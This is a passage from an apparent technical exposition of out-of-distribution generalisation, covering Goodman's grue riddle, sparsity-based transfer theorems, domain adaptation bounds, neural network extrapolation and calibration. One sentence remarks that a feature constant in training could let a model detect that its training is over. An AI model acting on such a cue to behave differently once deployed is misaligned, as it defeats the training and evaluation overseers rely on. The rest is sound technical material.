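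### Small errors, unlucky regions and random samples

Requiring the right label on every input in an infinite space is a severe standard. A weaker standard requires only that the learner's error be small under some distribution P. If the hierarchy is fixed, the learner can meet this standard by fitting all the labels in a large enough region X_n. The resulting function can be wrong only outside X_n, so its error is at most the probability of the inputs outside, which shrinks towards zero as the regions grow. But a look-up table would have the same guarantee, because the guarantee depends only on how rarely the unseen inputs occur.

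Tolerating errors helps less if the hierarchy is not known in advance. Suppose the target is again either the step function or "always 1", the training inputs all come from above 1,000, and P gives the numbers from 0 to 1,000 a total probability of 0.3. Any function the learner returns mislabels each of these numbers under one of the two targets, so its two errors add up to at least 0.3, and one of them is at least 0.15. Yang and colleagues prove that for every class with more than two functions, if P gives every input a positive probability, there is some error that no number of levels fixed in advance can rule out.

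That error may be tiny, however. If P gave the numbers from 0 to 1,000 a total probability of one in a million, this argument would show only that the learner risks an error of one in two million, which few users would mind. So the objection to exact identification is a good one when the candidate functions differ only on very rare inputs.

A learner can also do well if it keeps receiving corrections. Suppose it sees one number at a time, predicts the label, and is then told the right one. If it always predicts the label that most of the remaining candidates give, it makes at most one mistake on the class of three functions, whatever order the numbers come in. Yang and colleagues relate such mistake bounds to a classical theorem by Littlestone. But the mistake can come after any number of correct predictions, and the bound is of no use if nobody supplies the correct labels while the function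 is in use.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training regions are bad, because the region in its proof comes from an adversary who knows the class, and nobody has to train on such a region. The ordering by length, for instance, is a good one for automata. But a region can also be bad by accident. In the blood-test example, the rules "has the disease" and "is an older man" give nearly the same labels on the students and patients, though nobody chose them for that reason. A better training method wouldn't have solved the problem, since the adversary's region also depends only on the class and works against every learner.

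Real training data are usually closer to a random sample than to an adversary's choice, and this can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues prove that if the class is finite and the training distribution gives every input a positive probability, then enough draws will very probably identify the target, whichever function in the class it is. Consider, for each pair of functions, the set of inputs on which they disagree. Let α be the smallest probability of any of these sets, and let k be the number of functions. The chance that n draws miss at least one of the sets is at most

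k(k − 1)(1 − α)^n

If they miss none, only the target fits the labels, so the learner's error is zero under any test distribution. For the three functions, if the numbers from 0 to 1,000 have a training probability of 0.1, then α = 0.1 and 61 draws bring the bound below 1%. If their probability is one in a million, getting below 1% takes about 6.4 million draws. An input can lie inside the support, like those in the tails of the normal distribution, and still be too rare for training to reveal its label.

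If the support has gaps, random sampling may not help at all. Suppose the training distribution gives a positive probability to every number above 1,000 and none to the others. The learner can then see infinitely many different inputs, but the step function and "always 1" agree on all of them. Yang and colleagues prove that every class with at least three functions has a training distribution like this. If the test distribution covers the whole space, there is an error level that every learner exceeds at least half the time for some target, however large the sample. This is because every sample leaves the learner with too large an error for at least one of the two functions, so for one of them this must happen at least half the time.

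In some infinite classes, different functions can't agree on many of the observed inputs. Yang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a pair of whole numbers (t, y), and the label is 1 if the pair lies on the target line y = at + b. If the learner sees only inputs labeled 1, two of them identify the line, because different lines share at most one point. Inputs labeled 0 could be much less informative, since a million of them might lie on neither of two candidate lines.

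Similarly, if two holomorphic functions (functions differentiable in the complex numbers) agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere on any connected region containing it where both are defined. *Into the danger zone* (2026) uses classes of such functions to prove that learned functions can converge to the target far outside the training region, at a rate that depends on how regular the target is and how far the test inputs extend. The estimators in these proofs require advance knowledge of roughly where the test inputs will lie.

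## Simplicity and relevant features as grounds for extension

When several functions in a hypothesis class fit the sample and disagree outside it, a learning method has to return one. The usual advice is to return the simplest, but in 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle that makes this advice hard to apply.

### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined before a certain time t was green. That seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a new word, *grue*, for things that are either examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue.

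Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, imagine a gemmologist's notebook full of entries like "this emerald is green". These emeralds were all examined before t, so each is grue as well as green, and the notebook supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green". But the first emerald examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

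The "grue" problem does not require any emerald to change colour. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, notes that people sometimes define "grue" as green before a certain date and blue afterwards, and that some proposed solutions work only for that definition.

The stones examined before t make up the in-distribution region, and the later ones make up O. "Green" and "grue" agree on every stone in the first region and disagree on emeralds in O, much like "even" and "even and below 50" on the numbers from 0 to 99. The rule "expect more of the same" doesn't settle which predicate to extend, because predicting that later emeralds will be green and predicting that they will be grue both follow it.

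One could reply that "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. Carnap similarly suggested in 1947 that predicates fit for induction should not refer to particular times or places. Goodman answered that which word is more complicated depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* apply to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". The two languages are symmetric, so neither grammar nor meaning gives a reason to prefer ours. The lines and cubics of Ebtekar and colleagues have the same symmetry.

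Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", and when two hypotheses have equally good records, he prefers the one with the better entrenched words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Hume's view that induction is a matter of habit. Entrenchment describes how people choose their predicates and doesn't try to show that the choice will turn out well. It is also hard to apply to a neural network that starts from random numbers and has no history of predictions.

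*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists three possible faults in "grue": its reference to time, its definition, and the unnaturalness of the property it stands for. The account that follows is closest to the third because it assumes that the world comes divided into certain features.

### A pixel that was always red

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the riddle for an image classifier. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red. It then receives an image where that pixel is yellow.

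Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red corner and 1 for a yellow one. The intended function returns x. Another function returns x ⊕ y, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of x and y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Every training image had a red corner, so y was always 0 and the two functions agree on all of them. On images with a yellow corner, the second function labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

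A network can represent the second function almost as easily as the first, yet nobody seriously expects a real classifier to learn the second. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that classical learning theory does not explain even the easiest cases of generalisation outside the training distribution. The pixel can stand for anything that is constant in training and changes in use, including a sign that a model could use to detect that its training is over.

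Their explanation assumes that each input consists of separate features and that the learner prefers *sparse* hypotheses, which depend on only a few features. For the emeralds, the features are the time and the kind of stone, e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A hypothesis f returns 1 for green and 0 for blue. The "green" hypothesis is f = e. The "grue" hypothesis returns e before the critical time and 1 − e after it, so it needs both features. A learner limited to one feature cannot choose "grue".

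The same restriction determines the extension in the even-number example. If each number from 0 to 99 is written with two digits, "even" depends only on the units digit, while "even and below 50" depends on both. If the 20 training numbers include every units digit, as well as an even and an odd number with the same tens digit, then "even" is the only function of a single digit that fits them. This leaves one of the 2^80 possible extensions, and it is correct on all 50 numbers in O, although none of them were in the training set.

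### How rare a mistake can be in training

Aaronson and colleagues build up to their main theorem from a simpler one that ignores features. Let P be the training distribution of inputs and Q the distribution in use. The *weight ratio* at an error level ε is

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E) / Q(E) over all sets of inputs E with Q(E) ≥ ε

This quantity measures how much rarer a set of inputs can be in training than in use, counting only sets common enough in use to matter. It is strictly an infimum, since there may be no set that attains the smallest value. Aaronson and colleagues took it from *Domain adaptation*, a 2012 paper by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner about whether a larger sample from one distribution can replace a sample from another.

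Suppose the set of inputs on which h is wrong has probability at least ε under Q, the distribution in use. That set then has probability at least ε · ρ(ε) under P, the training distribution. A training sample large enough to rule out errors of size ε · ρ(ε) under P therefore also rules out errors of size ε under Q. The number of examples required rises by a factor of about 1/ρ(ε), up to a logarithmic factor.

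For the normal distributions centred on 0 in training and 3 in use, inputs above 4 have a probability of 0.16 in use, about 5,000 times their probability in training, so the ratio of training probability to probability in use is about 0.0002. Larger inputs are rarer in training relative to use, so no other set with a probability of 0.16 in use has a lower ratio, and ρ(0.16) is also about 0.0002. Guaranteeing an error below 16% in use takes roughly 5,000 times as many examples as guaranteeing it under the training distribution. For an error below 1%, the factor is about 200,000, because the relevant inputs are those above 5.3.

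The theorem guarantees nothing when the ratio is zero. In the earlier example, 10% of the numbers in use come from 50 to 99, which never appear in training, so ρ(0.1) = 0 and no amount of data guarantees an error below 10%. But ρ(0.2) is about 0.58, since any set with a probability of 0.2 in use must include some numbers that appear in training. Aaronson and colleagues say that most cases people care about have a ratio of zero.

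### Matching on the features that matter

The main theorem, their Theorem 3, gets around this by comparing P and Q only on some of the features. Each input is now a list of n features. Feat(h) is the set of features on which h depends, and h is *k-sparse* if there are at most k of them. The target f is k-sparse too. Let d be the VC dimension of the functions allowed once k features have been chosen. The learner receives

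m ≥ C · (d + k log n) / ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples, where C is a constant. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse hypothesis h that fits the sample has an error of at most ε under every distribution Q such that

Q_A = P_A, where A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f)

Here P_A and Q_A are the distributions of the features in A alone. Q can differ from P in any way on the other features, so the two distributions may have no inputs in common.

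The proof is short. Neither h nor f uses a feature outside A, so the values of the features in A determine whether h and f disagree on an input. Those values have the same distribution in training and in use, and so

Q(h ≠ f) = P(h ≠ f)

The right-hand side is an in-distribution error, which the classical theorem bounds for any hypothesis that fits the sample. The bound depends on the VC dimension of the k-sparse hypotheses, which form a union of at most n^k classes, one for each choice of features. A union of M classes of VC dimension d has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M, which is 4d + 10k ln n when M = n^k.

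The k log n term comes from not knowing in advance which k of the n features matter. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, it is 5 × 9.21, or about 46, and increasing n to a million would add only another 23. Suppose the 10,000 features are yes-or-no values and the learner can choose any function of five of them. By the standard bound for finite classes, about 6,600 examples are enough to be 95% confident that every function that fits them has an error below 1%. If the five relevant features were known in advance, about 2,500 examples would be enough.

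A further theorem relaxes the requirement that the distributions agree exactly on A. They may differ there as long as their weight ratio is at least some number r, but the learner then needs roughly 1/r times as many examples. This factor is again 5,000 if the features in A have the two normal distributions from above. If A contains only the animal and not the corner pixel, the learner needs no extra examples to handle the change of pixel.

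### Why the target's features are not enough

For the theorem to apply, the training and test distributions must match on the features of the hypothesis as well as those of the target, even though the target's features alone determine the right answer. In the XOR example, the target depends only on x, and cats and dogs can be exactly as common in use as in training. But x ⊕ y also fits the training images, and it is wrong on every image with a yellow corner. Because x ⊕ y depends on the corner pixel, A includes that pixel, and the two distributions don't match on A. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for x ⊕ y, although it does give one for x.

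Two hypotheses that fit the same sample can transfer to different sets of distributions. Someone with the learned function can find out which features it uses and check, without labels, whether those features have changed. The features the target depends on are harder to check because nobody knows for certain which they are.

The joint distribution of the features must also match between training and use. Suppose two binary features are each 1 half the time in both settings, but are always equal in training and always opposite in use. Comparing the features one at a time would show no change. But if the target is the first feature, a model that predicts it from the second will be right on every training example and wrong on every input in use.

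This case also shows a limit of choosing by sparsity, since both hypotheses use one feature and neither is sparser. The blood test fitted on students and patients had the same problem, because "is an older man" may be as simple a rule as "has the disease". Sparsity rules out x ⊕ y, which adds an unnecessary feature to the right one, but it doesn't rule out a function that replaces the right feature with a wrong one. If the right rule needs several features and the wrong rule needs only one, the wrong rule is sparser and would be chosen.

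More varied training data would help in both cases. If one training image in a hundred had a yellow corner, a set of 299 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single such image is enough to rule out x ⊕ y.

### An older bound and its divergence term

The best-known earlier theory comes from *domain adaptation*, the study of learning from one distribution for use on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error in use by a sum of three terms:

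R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ

The first term is the error under the training distribution. The last, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) for any single function h* in the class. The middle term is half of a *divergence*, which measures how differently two functions in the class can disagree under P and under Q:

d(P, Q) = 2 × the largest value of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in the class

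The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the function that attains λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use exceeds their rate in training by at most half the divergence. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these up bounds the error in use by the sum of the training error, half the divergence and λ. If the training error is 2%, half the divergence is 10 percentage points and λ is 5%, the error in use is at most 17%.

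The divergence has the advantage of needing no task labels. To estimate it, one labels every training input 0 and every input in use 1, then finds the classifier that best separates them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the divergence as essentially the error of that classifier, with a low error indicating a high divergence. The estimate can still need a lot of data. Even with 100,000 inputs from each distribution and a class of classifiers with a VC dimension of 10, the allowance for sampling error adds about 20 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence.

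But estimating λ requires labels from use, and λ can be large enough to make the bound uninformative. If cats and dogs swap labels, as in the example of concept shift, any function's errors in training and in use add up to 1, so λ = 1. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) concludes that adaptation is impossible if the best joint function performs badly.

Aaronson and colleagues argue that real problems almost never meet the condition of low divergence. In the cat-and-dog example, x and x ⊕ y agree on every training image and disagree on every image with a yellow corner. If both are in the class, the difference in their disagreement rates is 1, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%, even though only one pixel changed and it had nothing to do with the animal.

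The complaint is fair, but any bound that treats all functions in the class alike has to be this loose. The divergence term is the same for every function, so the bound must allow for x ⊕ y, which has a training error of 0 and an error of 100% in use. Restricting the class to one-feature hypotheses wouldn't lower the divergence either, provided the class contains "always cat" and the rule that calls an image a cat if its corner is red, because those two agree on every training image and disagree on every yellow image. The newer theorem avoids the problem because its condition depends on the particular hypothesis, but that condition involves Feat(f), which cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

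For noisy labels, Aaronson and colleagues take over λ from the older theory. Let opt be the lowest training error that any function in the class achieves, and suppose h has the lowest error on the sample. With enough examples, its error in use is at most

(opt + λ) / r + ε

where r is again a lower limit on the weight ratio, now on the features of h and of the best joint function. With opt = 3%, λ = 8% and exact agreement on those features (r = 1), this gives 11% plus ε. With r = 0.5 it gives 22% plus ε, and a concept shift that raises λ raises the bound too. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study which assumptions about the two distributions such learning needs.

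### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data from 2024, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on about 81,000 people in California and tested on about 59,000 in Texas, all in one of 30 common occupations. Each person had 711 columns, of which 287 belonged to features that earlier researchers had chosen for this task. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to exactly zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use.

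The accuracies below are averages of the accuracy on people above and below the income threshold, over five runs.

| Columns used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Adding columns beyond about 100 hardly changed the result in California but lowered it in Texas by up to 9.5 points. At about the same point, the model began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. A held-out test in California would have favoured the model with 449 columns and would not have revealed any problem with the models with 701 or 702. Still, the model with 449 columns did only 0.6 points worse in Texas than the best model there.

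Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association, not a test of the theorem. They compared the states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, and nobody knows which features the target uses. The table also suggests that sparsity isn't the only cause, since accuracy in Texas drops by 1.7 points between the last two rows while the number of columns barely changes. The weaker penalty also lets the weights grow, and large weights on columns that behave differently in Texas could account for much of the lost accuracy.

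### Who chooses the features

The theorem takes the list of features as given, so Goodman's objection still applies to the list. Suppose the labels for the stones are "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue". If emeralds stay green, the correct label is "grue" for an early emerald and "bleen" for a late one, so the function has to use the time. The rival function, which implies that late emeralds are blue, always returns "grue" for an emerald and "bleen" for a sapphire. It uses only one feature, the type of stone, so a learner that prefers sparse hypotheses will select it.

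The same difficulty arises with digits, without any unusual vocabulary. In base 10, the units digit is enough to tell whether a number is even. In base 3, a number is even exactly when the sum of its digits is even, so the rule needs every digit. Switching from base 10 to base 3 changes neither the numbers nor the target, but the rule for "even" is no longer sparse.

Aaronson and colleagues state this assumption openly. They say that experience always comes through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, and offer sparsity as a form of Occam's razor for such a world. A forum post, *The New Riddle of Induction*, goes further and argues that a neutral perspective on colour exists, and that a reasoner can be fairly confident, though not certain, of having it. That would answer Goodman only if speakers of the grue language were less justified in claiming the same confidence.

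For a machine, the features come from a sensor and from whoever prepared the data, and no ordinary camera records grue. This makes the list of features less arbitrary than a philosopher's choice of words, but it doesn't make the target sparse. In the classifier example, x already encodes whether the animal is a cat, whereas a camera supplies only pixels, and recognising a cat may take most of them. If the target uses 3,000 of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph, k log n is about 24,000, and P and Q must match on almost the whole image. Leaving out the corner pixel would reduce the number of features from 3,001 to 3,000, which is a weak reason to prefer x to x ⊕ y. Sparsity could give a stronger reason if an earlier stage had turned the pixels into a few meaningful features. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, likewise consider a good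 feature representation crucial for learning across distributions.

### Directions in place of features

Some changes of features are harmless, and Aaronson and colleagues adapt their theorem to those. Suppose the target depends only on x₁, but the recorded features are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The target then depends on both recorded features, but only through their sum, 2x₁. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs this way.

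A *k-subspace junta* is a function that depends on its input only through k weighted sums of the features:

f(x) = g(Wx)

where W is a table of weights with k rows and n columns. A rotation of the coordinates changes W but not k. The proof of transfer is nearly the same as before. The set A becomes the space spanned by the rows of W for the hypothesis and for the target, and P and Q must match after projection onto that space. In directions at right angles to it, they can differ in any way.

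This generality requires many more examples. When g comes from a standard family built out of polynomials, the bound on the VC dimension grows with k · n instead of k log n. For k = 5 and n = 10,000, that is 50,000 instead of 46. The growth with n is unavoidable because even the simplest case, a single weighted sum compared with zero, has a VC dimension of n.

Some restriction on g is also necessary. Suppose g(z) is 1 if the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 if it is even, and suppose the inputs' first feature is 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their other features are 0. If the first feature's weight is between 0 and 1 and is written in binary, multiplying it by 2, 4 or 8 moves its first, second or third digit into the units place, and g returns that digit. The weight can therefore be chosen to give these inputs any labels, so the class has infinite VC dimension even though g is fixed.

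Subspace juntas do not solve the riddle of grue, and in one respect they make it worse. Let e be 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire, and let l be 1 for a late examination and 0 for an early one. The grue hypothesis returns 1 when exactly one of these is 1, that is, when e + l = 1. It depends on two features, but only through one weighted sum. Both "green" and "grue" are therefore 1-subspace juntas, so counting directions, unlike counting features, does not distinguish them.

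The transfer theorem remains correct, since late stones change the distribution of e + l, so the grue hypothesis gets no guarantee. One could exclude that hypothesis by requiring g to be a single cut-off, because "green" needs one cut-off and "grue" needs two. But these counts would be reversed in a language whose labels are "grue" and "bleen". Switching between the languages is not a rotation, so a definition of simplicity that is unchanged by rotations may still change with the language.

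### Familiar on the features that matter

Although the theorem depends on a choice of features, it changes what it means for an input to lie outside the training distribution. A photograph of a cat with a yellow corner pixel is outside the support if every training image had a red one. A detector that flags every such image would reject photographs that the classifier x classifies correctly, because they are ordinary on the feature that x uses.

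The numbers from 50 to 99 are also outside the training support, but their units digits are familiar. For example, 73 ends in 3, which occurs in training as often as any other units digit, so 73 is not new to a learned function that uses only the units digit. The target "even and below 50" also depends on the tens digit, and no training number has 7 as its tens digit. Whether 73 is familiar in the sense that matters for transfer therefore depends on the target and the learned function as well as the training distribution.

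## When outputs are numbers, classes or probabilities

Whether a learned function transfers to unfamiliar inputs also depends on the kind of output it returns. Even at a single input, the same function's output can be far off when treated as a number, correct when treated as a class, and poorly scored when treated as a probability.

### One line and three kinds of output

Suppose the target function is x², the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the learner fits a straight line by least squares. With enough data, it returns

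h(x) = x − 1/6

The line's error is |x² − x + 1/6|, which is 1/6 (about 0.17) at both ends of the interval and smaller in between. But at x = 3, the target is 9 and the line gives 2.83, an error of 6.17.

Suppose the user only wants to know whether the value is above 0.25. The target passes 0.25 at x = 0.5, and the line passes it at x = 5/12, or about 0.417. h is wrong only between those two points, which is 8.3% of [0, 1]. From 1 to 3 both are above 0.25, so h makes no mistakes there and does better as a classifier on that part of the shifted region than on the region it was trained on.

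This is partly luck. The error of 6.17 at x = 3 doesn't change the predicted class because the target there is 8.75 above the threshold. If the threshold were 4, neither function would reach it on [0, 1], so h would make no mistakes in training. But h would be wrong on half of [1, 3], because the target passes 4 at x = 2 and the line doesn't reach it until x = 4.17. The direction of the shift also matters. With the original threshold, h is wrong on all of [−3, −1], where the line is negative and the target is at least 1.

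The *logistic function*, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), can turn a value into a probability. With z = 10 × (value − 0.25), a value of 0.25 gives a probability of 0.5. At x = 3 the line gives z = 25.8, and the probability is only 6 × 10^−12 below 1. If the true probabilities came from the same formula with x² in place of h, they would also be almost 1 at x = 3, so the error of 6.17 in the value would cause almost no error in the probability. On [0, 1] the two sets of probabilities would differ by up to 0.20.

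But suppose outcomes at x = 3 are noisier than that, and the true probability of a "yes" is 0.95. By predicting "yes", h is right 95% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy. The *log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. One time in twenty the answer is "no" and h's loss is 25.8, so its average loss is about 0.05 × 25.8 = 1.29. Returning 0.95 would give the minimum, 0.20, and even returning 0.5 would give a lower loss than h, 0.69.

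### How close a number has to be

A learned number almost never equals the target exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.17, h is good on all of [0, 1] but fails just past x = 1.003. With a tolerance of 1, it stays good until x = 1.54. A tolerance can also be a percentage of the target, which changes which region looks worse. At x = 3, h is 69% too low, but at x = 0.1, inside the training region, it is off by more than seven times the target.

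A closer fit on the training region doesn't solve the problem outside it. If we replace the line with n straight pieces that join evenly spaced points on the curve between 0 and 1, the largest error on [0, 1] is 1/(4n²). The last piece has a slope of 2 − 1/n. If it continues to x = 3, it returns 5 − 2/n, so the error there is 4 + 2/n. With 10 pieces, the largest error on [0, 1] is 0.0025 and the error at x = 3 is 4.2. With 1,000 pieces, they are 0.00000025 and 4.002.

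Many neural networks are built from *ReLU* units, which return zero on one side of a breakpoint and a straight line on the other. When the input is a single number, the graph of such a network's output is made of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² on [−3, 3] with networks of twelve ReLU units. Going from 5 training points to 150 raised the number of breakpoints in use only from 10 to 12, but cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the breakpoints ended up in better places. Nothing in the data leads the network to put useful breakpoints beyond 3. If its last piece has a slope of about 6, its prediction continues as roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.

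A finite ReLU network has finitely many breakpoints along any line, so it becomes linear far enough from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how quickly this happens for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. In any fixed direction away from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and it comes within ε of that constant at a distance of order 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly straight a short distance outside the training range, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) proves linear extrapolation for deeper networks too, and shows that networks that multiply their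 features together extrapolate as polynomials instead.

A network may extrapolate poorly even when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised setting, the network learns a linear target everywhere if there is enough data and the training support extends in every direction from the origin. When they held one input feature constant, or allowed some features to take only one sign, the errors outside the training region were much larger. They suggest the same thing happens when an image collection shows camels only in deserts, because some combinations of features are missing.

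Other kinds of unit fail in other ways. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, and the network's predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tried GELU units, which are common in transformers. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other, but the network contained units facing both ways, so its predictions grew on both sides. The growth was only linear, and at x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, when the target was 40,000.

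Networks extrapolate well when their activation functions match the target. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| correctly if the training data include the corner at 0, since |x| consists of two straight pieces. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic target, while four-layer ones could not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. Choosing the two-layer network would require knowing or guessing that the target was quadratic.

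*Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) presents WeightCaster, a method for learning how the function changes across the training region and continuing that change outside it. WeightCaster divides the training inputs into rings by their distance from a chosen point, fits a simple model in each ring, here a straight line, and learns one rule that turns each ring's line into the next. Outside the training region, it keeps applying the rule. For x², the slopes of successive lines rise by a constant amount, so a method that continued this pattern could follow the curve beyond 1.

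Nzoyem tested it on a tilted cosine wave and on readings from two air-quality sensors, with all test inputs outside the training range. The table gives mean squared errors. A Gaussian process is a standard method that also returns error bars, and Engression is a recent method designed for such inputs.

| Method | Cosine, inside | Cosine, outside | Sensors, inside | Sensors, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
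| Ordinary network | 0.0002 | 2.37 | 0.318 | 0.228 |
| Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 1.40 | 0.320 | 0.705 |
| Engression | 0.508 | 1.32 | 0.324 | 0.160 |
| WeightCaster | 0.0019 | 0.35 | 0.348 | 0.138 |

On the cosine wave, the ordinary network's error was about a ninth of WeightCaster's inside the training range and almost seven times WeightCaster's outside it. On the sensors, WeightCaster was the worst of the four methods inside the range and the best outside. Choosing by the inside error would have picked the wrong method for outside inputs both times. But these are two small problems with one input number each. The rule that carries one line into the next is also a strong assumption that suits a regular wave, although Nzoyem describes the method as free of explicit inductive biases. The error bars are no wider outside the training range than inside it, so they don't show when the assumption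 fails.

### Probabilities without a right answer

The target x² is well defined at x = 3, but the training distribution alone doesn't determine a correct probability there. As Chen and Xia pointed out, p(y|x) could be anything outside the training support. Its definition, p(x, y) / p(x), gives 0/0 there. The 0.95 at x = 3 was therefore an extra assumption. To judge a predicted probability outside the support, we have to supply a standard, and there are at least three reasonable ones.

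The most demanding standard is the true conditional probability. Using it means assuming that one rule for outcomes covers the whole input space, as researchers usually do when they study covariate shift. Anyone who can collect enough outcomes at x = 3 can then check a prediction against it. By this standard, the best answer is 0.95.

Another standard is to express ignorance by giving the answer one would give without seeing the input. Half of the training inputs have a value above 0.25, so this answer is 0.5. At x = 3, it is the coin toss that had a lower log loss than h. The training frequencies are a cautious answer only when no class dominates. If 99% of a hospital's training patients were healthy, the program would tell an entirely unfamiliar patient that they had a 99% chance of being healthy. Giving every class the same probability avoids this, but ignores the fact that the disease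 is rare.

The third standard is refusal, which adds an option to the output space and so needs its own reward. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, set up a task with a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.8. At x = 3, answering "yes" has an expected reward of 0.75, so refusing is worse. If the true probability were 0.5, the expected reward for answering would be −1.5. A function that always refused outside the training support would be perfect by this standard, even if it could have answered most of those inputs correctly.

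Distance from the training data is also a poor reason to refuse to answer if the data already determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which, for a model that had recovered the right rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries. Distance-based methods ranked exactly these queries as the most uncertain. But the 56.3% depends on which rules count as candidates, just as the labels from 50 upwards depended on whether "even and below 50" counted as a candidate.

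### Scoring rules and calibration

The usual way to judge predicted probabilities against known outcomes is with a *proper scoring rule*, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability q equals the true probability p. The rule is *strictly* proper if only q = p gives this lowest value.

The log loss is strictly proper. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. The *Brier score*, the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper too, because its expected value is

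(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since every q above 0.5 leads to the same class. The absolute difference between q and the outcome isn't proper. With p = 0.95, its expected value keeps falling as q rises to 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

A function is *calibrated* if outcomes occur as often as its probabilities imply. For example, 70% of the inputs to which it gives 0.7 should have label 1. With more than two classes, there are several versions of calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) separates top-label calibration, which concerns only the most probable class, from class-wise calibration and from canonical calibration, which concerns the whole list of probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. For example, returning 0.5 for every input in [0, 1] is perfectly calibrated for predicting whether x² is above 0.25.

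The measures can disagree sharply about the same prediction. The table compares three predictions at x = 3, where the true probability is 0.95.

| Prediction | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Almost 1 (the learned function) | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The learned function is the worst of the three by log loss, but it is nearly as good as the truth by Brier score, and its calibration gap of 0.05 looks small. The rankings differ because the log loss of a confident mistake has no upper limit, while its Brier score is at most 1. Reporting that a model is "well calibrated outside its training distribution" can therefore leave out the errors that matter most to someone who bets heavily on its predictions.

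Calibration can also fail without any input leaving the support. Suppose a program gives 0.7 to two equally common groups of patients whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. It is calibrated because the average true probability is 0.7. If the second group makes up 90% of patients when the program is used, that average falls to 0.54, although the true probability within each group is unchanged. A program that returned each patient's true probability would have stayed calibrated, but checking calibration on held-out data can't distinguish the two programs.

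### What networks do far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU classifiers are almost always very confident far enough from the training data. Past the last breakpoint, each class's score is a linear function of the distance, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. As this gap grows, the *softmax*, which generalises the logistic function to several classes, gives the top class a probability close to 1. The same happens to h as x increases.

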